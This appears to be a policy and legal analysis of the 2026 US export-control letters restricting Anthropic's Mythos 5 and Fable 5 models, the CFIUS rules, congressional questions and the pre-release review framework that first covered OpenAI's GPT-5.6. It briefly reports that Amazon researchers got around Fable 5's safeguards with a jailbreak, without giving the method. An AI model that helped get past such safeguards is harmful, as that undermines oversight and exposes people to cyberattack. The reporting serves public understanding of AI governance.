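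But a partner may have commercial interests of its own. Amazon's Nova models and Google's Gemini compete with Claude. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the conflicts of interest in these relationships "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". A company could report a weakness in a rival's model without reporting a similar one in its own.

The known facts don't suggest that Amazon acted to harm a competitor. It was one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its spokesperson confirmed that the shutdown affected AWS, according to the Miami Herald. Jassy also told Bessent that the problem went beyond Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations. The other companies are harder to judge, because the reports don't name them or indicate whether they had tested Fable 5. If they were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's finding, the warnings officials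 received, at least six in all, rested on a single piece of evidence.

Anthropic could not test that evidence without knowing what officials had seen. A developer in that position can't reproduce the problem or show that it is harmless, so its only sure way to comply is to shut the model down. Officials had less than a day between Amazon's report and the 1 p.m. call to test the finding themselves, and the published accounts don't mention any government test in that period. Moussouris blamed the outcome on a "misread of the research paper" and a shortage of experts who understand how closely defensive work resembles an attack. Axios reported that several recent departures from the White House had raised doubts about how much cybersecurity expertise the administration still had.

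The episode may also make companies less candid. Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on June 9, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company. Demir's source said the government had approved the release. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about future models. Developers may also become more careful with their partners. They might, for instance, give a cloud company less help with its testing if they expect the results to go to the White House.

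Security professionals raised a different objection. Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions, and nearly 150 people had signed it by June 16. The signatories came from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them regularly used other models for security work. They argued that taking away the best defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly.

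An administration official had told Axios on June 13 that no other model posed the same threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos. That contradicts the letter, but it doesn't rule out the narrower point made by Stamos and Anthropic, that other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. Mythos could be far ahead overall even if Amazon's prompts had reached only abilities that other models also had. The administration also attacked Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

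### How government learns about foreign investors

Amazon and Google are American companies, so the government doesn't screen their investments in Anthropic as foreign ones. A foreign investor with similar access to a developer's technology could face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it or order the investor to sell.

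CFIUS used to review only deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. In 2018, Congress extended its authority to minority stakes in businesses that work with critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The law sets no minimum size for these stakes. CFIUS can review one if it brings any of the following:

- access to "material nonpublic technical information"
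- a seat on the board, an observer's place or the right to nominate someone
- a role in important decisions about the technology, data or infrastructure, beyond voting shares.

For a critical technology, "material nonpublic technical information" means unpublished knowledge needed to design, develop, test or produce it. This does not include financial results, so access to weekly revenue figures alone would not bring a foreign investment under review. If a frontier model qualified as a critical technology, an investment that gave a foreign investor access to source code or training methods, which some of the cloud companies in the FTC study received, probably would.

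Many CFIUS filings are voluntary, but the parties must file if the American business develops a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. They must file at least 30 days before completing the deal, and the penalty for failing to do so can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. So when BIS adds a technology to its control list, more investors may have to report to CFIUS.

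Suppose a Japanese electronics company agrees to buy 3% of an American AI developer, and the contract lets its engineers study how the developer trains its models. If that training technology is on the export control list and needs a licence for Japan, the companies must file with CFIUS. If it doesn't need a licence, they probably don't have to file, although CFIUS may still be able to review the deal. If the Japanese company receives only shares and financial accounts, CFIUS probably has no authority to review the deal.

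The June 12 order probably didn't make any filing compulsory, because it required licences for two models through a letter to one company, and the definition of critical technologies relies mainly on published control lists.

A CFIUS filing covers who owns the investor and what rights the investor will receive. The law keeps filings confidential, so the public often can't tell whether a review took place. SK Telecom's joint project with Anthropic might have involved technical information. If the companies filed in 2023, CFIUS would have learned about the investment and the project, but not that SK Telecom would get access to Mythos three years later, because becoming a customer doesn't require a filing.

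## Export controls on the use of a model

The government learns about investors through CFIUS and about recipients through export licence applications. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent one company a letter requiring licences for the use of two AI models. It withdrew the controls 18 days later, and no court has decided whether they were lawful.

### What officials learn from a licence application

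Suppose an American company wants to sell a thermal camera on BIS's control list to a security firm in India. Before shipping it, the company sends BIS an application that describes the camera, names the buyer and the final user, and explains the purpose. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications. Officials consider whether the camera might end up with somebody else, which export law calls diversion, and they can compare the names with intelligence the exporter has never seen. They may refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. The exporter must keep records of the sale for five years.

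Companies normally use published rules to work out whether they need a licence. They look up the item on the Commerce Control List, check the destination and consider whether they know of a forbidden use. Two companies selling the same camera to the same firm should get the same answer.

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, and the company must stop those exports at once. The company gives BIS names and purposes only if it then applies for a licence. BIS has used these letters when a published rule would have taken too long. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China, and in October it published a rule that applied to other chipmakers too.

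### The letters of June 12, June 26 and June 30

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June 12 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license", meaning one for a particular transaction, before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the wording.

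The June 12 letter was stricter for Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States than the usual deemed-export rules. Under those rules, an employer normally needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's home country, so it might need one for a Chinese engineer but not for a Canadian. The letter covered every country, so it applied to both.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in the Miami Herald. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics. These accounts are compatible if Lutnick named the kind of risk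 the law requires but described no evidence for it.

The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but none of the published accounts mentions an application from Anthropic. A company can't easily apply for a licence for each customer when its product has hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's technical staff instead met officials almost every day, including at the Commerce Department on June 15. If Anthropic told officials about its users in that period, it probably did so in these meetings rather than on a licence form.

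The second letter, on June 26, went to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Lutnick removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations listed in an attachment called Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The approved organisations were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The news reports on the letter don't reproduce Annex A or explain who drew it up.

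As worded, the June 12 letter had never barred American companies from letting their American employees use Mythos 5. Annex A helped the listed companies because they no longer had to separate their staff by nationality. Unlike the spring list of 111 organisations, Annex A also had legal force, so Anthropic could now face penalties for giving foreign employees of an unlisted organisation access without a licence.

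Semafor noted that the second letter did not mention Fable 5, and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quoted Lutnick as writing that other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice". So Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials were relying on knowing who the users were. They could read a list of about 100 organisations using Mythos 5, but for Fable 5 they had to depend on the safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got around.

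On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in another letter to Brown. He said publicly that the decision followed BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | What Commerce could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person | Keep the requirement "until further notice" |
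| June 26 | No licence needed for Annex A organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign staff | No change | Change the list at any time |
| June 30 | No licence needed | No licence needed | Impose a licence requirement again |

### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick's June 30 letter records Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models, and inform the government of malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists these commitments. The firm represented a customer that sued over the June 12 order, so it had an interest in the dispute, but it quotes the letter directly.

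Anthropic said in its own announcement that it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government access to future frontier models before release, inform it quickly about jailbreaks, and reserve computing power for joint research.

None of the published commitments requires Anthropic to hand over a list of customers, even though the administration was asking for a complete list in mid-June. Anthropic may have supplied one before June 30, but neither side has confirmed it. The promise to report malicious activity could lead Anthropic to name individual users. The published summaries don't define "malicious", set a deadline for a report or specify which office should receive it.

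Lutnick reserved the right to impose licences again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers can't judge how likely another shutdown is without knowing exactly what Anthropic agreed to do. On September 2, Lutnick said that the administration trusted the company and that "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

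### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to certain countries' military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the most detailed public analysis of the June 12 letter, calls the letter's use of export law novel. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its ECRA power over emerging technologies before.

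Section 4817 gives Commerce some support. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice. In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

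Section 744.22(b) doesn't require public notice, but its purpose is narrower. Mayer Brown accepts that officials had factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but the firm found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

The government could reply that an intelligence service would be unlikely to apply under its own name. It might use a company in Canada or an employee in California, so a rule limited to addresses in China and Russia would miss the most capable adversaries. A licence requirement is also less severe than a ban, at least in theory, because BIS can approve harmless users. However, section 744.22(b) refers to specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk. Use by every foreigner in the world does not seem to be a specific export, particularly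 when Commerce had not explained why a Canadian engineer posed the same risk as a Chinese officer. Section 4817 is not tied to particular countries and would probably be the better basis for a worldwide requirement, if Commerce had followed the required process.

#### Is a model "technology"?

Export law covers goods, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use something else. The plans for a missile guidance system qualify because an engineer needs them to build the system. A model's weights might also qualify because they are information needed to run the model. Mayer Brown notes that the June 12 letter treated the model itself as the controlled item and did not identify any product that the model was necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier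 and was not written with AI in mind.

Officials may have been thinking mainly about the models' answers. BIS already controls some technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences, so an answer that explained how to build such a tool might need a licence in some cases. This would fit Mayer Brown's narrower reading, that BIS was trying to control the models' offensive output rather than claim authority over AI models generally. But this rationale would more easily justify controlling particular answers than all use of Fable 5, most of which has nothing to do with hacking.

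#### Is remote access an export?

Even if a model is technology, a customer in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights. BIS had addressed similar situations in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises:

- In 2009, BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create data and sends the data abroad.
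- In 2011, it concluded that a cloud provider doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff just because customers keep controlled data on its system.
- In 2014, it concluded that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, provided they don't download it.

The 2014 opinion is closest to Anthropic's case because a customer of Fable 5 uses the program on somebody else's machine and receives only the results. Companies have relied for years on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote its analysis at the end of June. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an expansion from transfers of sensitive technology to "the mere usage" of a model.

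The opinions don't settle the matter. Latham & Watkins points out that each depended on its own facts and that BIS never intended them as complete rules for cloud computing. BIS also wrote them long before a program could answer a request with working attack code. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that remote access to controlled technology can count as an export. A foreign customer who reads a secret design on a screen, for instance, has received it without downloading a file. Commerce could have argued the same about a dangerous answer from Mythos 5.

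The government's case was probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them may work with weights or source code, and deemed-export rules exist to control that kind of access. The case was weakest for a foreign customer asking ordinary questions through a website.

### Kessler's defence and the questions from Congress

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the June 12 decision at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. Asked about the reported warning from Amazon's chief executive, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the models, and that this kind of assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026).

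Kessler didn't give a date for the evaluation he cited or describe its results. It could have been a new test of the jailbreak or a general assessment from before the launch, when the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards. This matters because people close to Anthropic say the government had raised no objection to releasing the model on June 9.

Kessler also confirmed that State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the decision, and said they didn't have to. BIS consults them on licence applications but doesn't necessarily do so for is-informed letters. BIS can therefore act within hours, which is the best argument for using a letter when a model is already on sale. A published rule would have taken much longer, and explaining it might have told attackers where to look for the weakness. But Commerce then decides with less advice. The Defense Department and the intelligence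 agencies had reportedly favoured controls, but the three departments had no formal opportunity to question a worldwide restriction.

The four House members had sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for a reply by June 26. They wanted to know which tests supported the decision, whether other developers' models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who could decide to restore access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting. Lutnick sent Anthropic the Annex A letter on the day of their deadline, but no written reply to the members has become public.

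Kessler's testimony answers a few of their questions. He made clear that there was no interagency review and named CAISI as the office responsible for technical assessments. He did not provide the evidence or explain why officials singled out Anthropic's models when experts said others could produce the same results. On whether Commerce might send similar letters to other developers, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the review process in President Trump's June order. That process is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to take part now has to consider that it might receive a letter.

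Members of both parties were uneasy. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

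### Customers, allies and the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic's customers had no warning. Commerce dealt only with Anthropic, and the letters didn't require Commerce or Anthropic to notify the businesses that depended on Fable 5. Many contracts also didn't cover an interruption this long. Spencer Fane explains that 18 days is longer than the brief outages for which customers usually get a credit, but may be too short to let them end the contract. It advises customers to demand a clause requiring their AI supplier to tell them promptly about any is-informed letter. Such a clause would give customers information that export rules don't entitle them to, though in June it might have given them only a few hours' notice.

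Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23, it sued the government in federal court in Washington in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

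The case would have tested the arguments about technology and remote access, but it would not have been easy to win. ECRA exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of government agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce lacked the power to issue the order or had violated the Constitution, rather than just that the decision was unreasonable.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on these arguments. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports the dismissal. A future customer could raise the same objections, but would need a ruling before the government and the developer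 resolved their dispute.

The order treated allied countries the same as adversaries. As worded, it required Anthropic to get a licence even before letting the UK's AI Security Institute use the finished Fable 5 model, though the institute had helped test its safeguards. Axios reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered when they lost the models. The order was still in force when Lutnick accompanied President Trump to the Group of Seven summit in France, and it applied to all the group's other members, including Britain, Canada and Japan. None of these accounts describes a formal protest from an allied government.

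Annex A did not help allies, because the approved organisations were based in the United States. A British bank that already had Mythos Preview could keep using it, but had to wait for Mythos 5 even after Commerce withdrew the controls.

### The earlier control on model weights

Commerce already had a published control on AI models when it wrote to Anthropic, but had stopped enforcing it a year earlier. The control, entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, covered the weights of the most advanced models. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

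The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It excluded open models, whose weights anyone could download, and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the open model that used the most. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models trained with more operations appeared. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS believed in January 2025 that no existing model met the conditions, but expected some to do so soon.

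An exporter would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, and BIS would have refused by default for most destinations. When a developer applied to put a copy of its model in a data centre abroad, BIS would have learned where the copy was going and who would hold it. The rule did not require a licence to let foreign customers use a model that stayed on American servers, so BIS would have learned little from it about who used Fable 5.

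On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The rule's text remained in the regulations. BIS sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

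Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce could set the rule aside in this way. GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It concluded that the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce argued that it had only announced the start of a process and was using its enforcement discretion. GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal, but not for the order that staff immediately stop enforcing the whole rule.

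GAO's decision did not make Commerce resume enforcement, but it left companies unsure of their liability, because the government can bring a case up to five years after an export violation. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule. The uncertainty lasted until November 19, when BIS formally removed most of the rule, including entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

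The GAO decision also shows why a letter to one company gets less scrutiny. The Congressional Review Act doesn't apply to rules that address a named party's own circumstances. GAO found that the May 2025 press release, in which Commerce announced that it would ignore a published rule, affected everybody subject to the EAR, so this exception did not apply and Commerce had to submit a formal report to Congress. The June 12 letter concerned only Anthropic and two of its models, so Commerce could probably restrict hundreds of millions of users without submitting anything to Congress.

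### The Remote Access Security Act and BIS policy since July

Congress was working on the remote access problem before Anthropic released Mythos. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and punish under ECRA.

The bill's supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, but their statements about the limits of existing law became awkward for Commerce after it wrote to Anthropic. Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor, told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that Democrats agreed existing law did not explicitly cover it. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the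 Senate bill, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone remotely trained a model on American chips. WilmerHale says BIS itself had lobbied for the legislation, apparently because it thought it needed the power.

A court would not have to accept legislators' views of what an older law means, and Congress sometimes passes a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Still, Commerce would have had to explain why it had supported a bill to grant a power it later used without new legislation.

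The House and Senate texts differ in ways that would matter for AI models. The House version applies to any "foreign person" who reaches an item subject to US export law through a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The text lists no countries, although Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The House version could support a requirement as broad as the one in June, but it would not settle whether a model is an item that export law covers.

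The Senate version is more specific about the danger. According to Latham & Watkins, it mentions remote access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. *Remote Access Security Act*, a web summary of the Senate bill by PRIA, says the bill is aimed at foreign "persons of concern" and would require a public report within a year and a meeting with industry. Another PRIA summary says the bill covers items on the Commerce Control List that foreigners use through rented cloud infrastructure. If that is right, the bill would apply to a Chinese company renting chips to train its own model, but probably not to somebody asking Fable 5 questions. Frontier model weights also no longer have their own entry on the list, now that entry 4E091 is gone.

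The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by early December. In July, Freshfields thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Eastland reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to include three export-control measures in the defence bill, all concerned with chips or chipmaking equipment. The Act was not among them. Unless the Senate passes it separately or leaders add it late, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

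BIS has not published a general control on AI models since it withdrew the Anthropic restrictions. Mayer Brown had suggested publishing one under 0Y521, the Commerce Control List's temporary category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. BIS could use it to publish the technical abilities that would make a model subject to a licence, so that every developer could check its own models in advance.

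BIS's main step since July has been the November rule on chips in foreign data centres. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule on remote access to "chips and servers", written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule does not cover finished models, but it includes a new power to send is-informed letters about specified exports, which shows that BIS wants to keep the option of using such letters.

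The rule also states BIS's position that it can regulate some remote access without new legislation, though WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of it. The argument is easier to make for chips than for Claude, because a chip in Malaysia has physically left the United States and BIS treats a change in how its owner uses it as a new transfer. When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5 on a server in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia and only its answers cross the border.

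## Government review before release and the choice of first customers

The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models after they were on sale. That same summer, the government began asking developers to show it new models before release and to submit the names of their first customers. No law requires developers to agree, but OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6 in late June 2026. Government records show that officials were still approving customer names for AI developers in mid-September.

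### Testing agreements with CAISI

The government's first agreements on unreleased models covered research and testing and didn't address who could use the models. On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a notice from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would study how to measure and reduce the models' risks, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

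CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

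Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so officials can learn what a model would do for someone who got past its protections. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Neither announcement mentions customer names or access lists. The agreements might contain a clause on the subject, but the dispute over Mythos suggests that nobody relied on one. Although Anthropic had worked with the institute since 2024, White House officials complained in June 2026 that they had learned late about some 50 users. CAISI is officially the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, but only for testing and research. The Congressional Research Service adds that the 2024 agreements did not include every frontier developer or make the testing transparent to the public.

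### What section 3 of the June order provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, linked model testing to the choice of first users. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to create a benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The classified benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities, and a model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. Since the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would apparently not qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret criteria, and that the public gets no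 chance to comment on them.

Under the framework, a developer can do three things, according to the text published by The White House:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- collaborate with the government to select the trusted partners that will get early access.

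The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to release a model to 20 companies on September 1 and to the public on October 1, officials could have it from August 2, about two months before the public.

The order does not specify who makes the final decision on trusted partners. To "collaborate" could mean that officials have a veto or only that they offer an opinion.

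Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. This limits only section 3, not the export laws that Commerce invoked against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had treated the voluntary review as compulsory.

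### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model ready before officials had finished the framework. The company had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to start with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

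OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the plan on Wednesday, June 24. That day he also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, goes further, reporting that Lutnick warned the company not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. OpenAI had already shown its plans to senior officials but, like Anthropic, found that agreement from some offices did not guarantee agreement from the rest.

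The preview began on June 26. About 20 organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not disclose their names.

OpenAI and the government seem to have had similar views of what the model could do. The source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "critical" threshold for cyber risk and wanted to release it broadly.

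CAISI carried out extra tests during the preview. OpenAI also sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*, which cites Axios. The public launch followed on July 9 after a 13-day preview, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. The request may have delayed the launch by less than 13 days, because OpenAI was also planning to have outside experts continue attacking the model's safeguards during the preview.

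### Whether officials approved each customer

OpenAI described the government's role differently to its staff and to the public. In a memo on June 25, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The company's public announcement the next day mentioned only trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The memo describes a veto, whereas the announcement could mean only that OpenAI told officials who the customers were.

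News reports differ in the same way. An Agence France-Presse report in Khaleej Times, *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026), says the government is validating access client by client. A Reuters report in TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, says OpenAI is sharing the partners' details with the authorities. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance, but also that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback.

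The best evidence came out in a lawsuit four months later. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for them on September 1. On October 30, ONCD sent it an index of the records the government was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index lists 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". All were emails except one Commerce Department letter. The government said it withheld the messages because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes.

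So developers chose which names to submit, and officials told them which ones they had approved. The index does not identify the models, but the earliest of the 28 messages dates from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, so some of the emails very probably concern that model. The Commerce letter may be the June 26 letter that exempted a list of organisations using Mythos 5. OpenAI's public wording was accurate but did not mention that the government had decided which names to approve.

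It is much less clear how closely officials examined the names. None of these accounts mentions a customer the government rejected or describes what the lists contained besides names. Officials might have checked every company's owners against intelligence files or just glanced at 20 familiar names before agreeing.

The approval had no evident legal force either. If OpenAI had added another customer without asking, it would have broken an understanding with the White House, as officials believed Anthropic had done in the spring. By the summer, though, developers were sending their lists to a particular office, ONCD.

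### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the government had completed the framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, officials presented it at a White House meeting to companies including those three, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

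The text remains secret. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A list of first customers would be of little use for an open model, because anyone can download it. But leaving open models out means that officials may not get to test a powerful one before release. Nolan notes that Washington worries most about open models from Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, though a voluntary American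 review would probably not have reached those companies anyway.

During the review, a covered model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. These logs would help investigate a leak by a government tester, but they would not show which customers used the model after the review.

The framework also limits employees' access during the review. Axios does not specify whose employees, but Nolan understands it to mean the developer's own. If so, officials would gain some control over users who are not on customer lists. This would be a burden for developers, who use unreleased models in their own work.

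Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then see nearly the same product as customers, but the developer would have less time to fix any problems they found. Several parts of the administration will take part in the review, so a developer could still satisfy one office and then hear from another, as OpenAI did in June.

The framework has not produced a public list of trusted partners. After the August meeting, it was unclear who would qualify and whether foreign governments could be included. That matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

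The government's reasons for secrecy have changed. In August, the White House official implied that the framework was not classified, telling Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." In October, ONCD withheld all seven pages, partly under the exemption for national security information, which applies only to classified material. Officials may have classified the text after August, or the August remark may have been imprecise. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of November 6.

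### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

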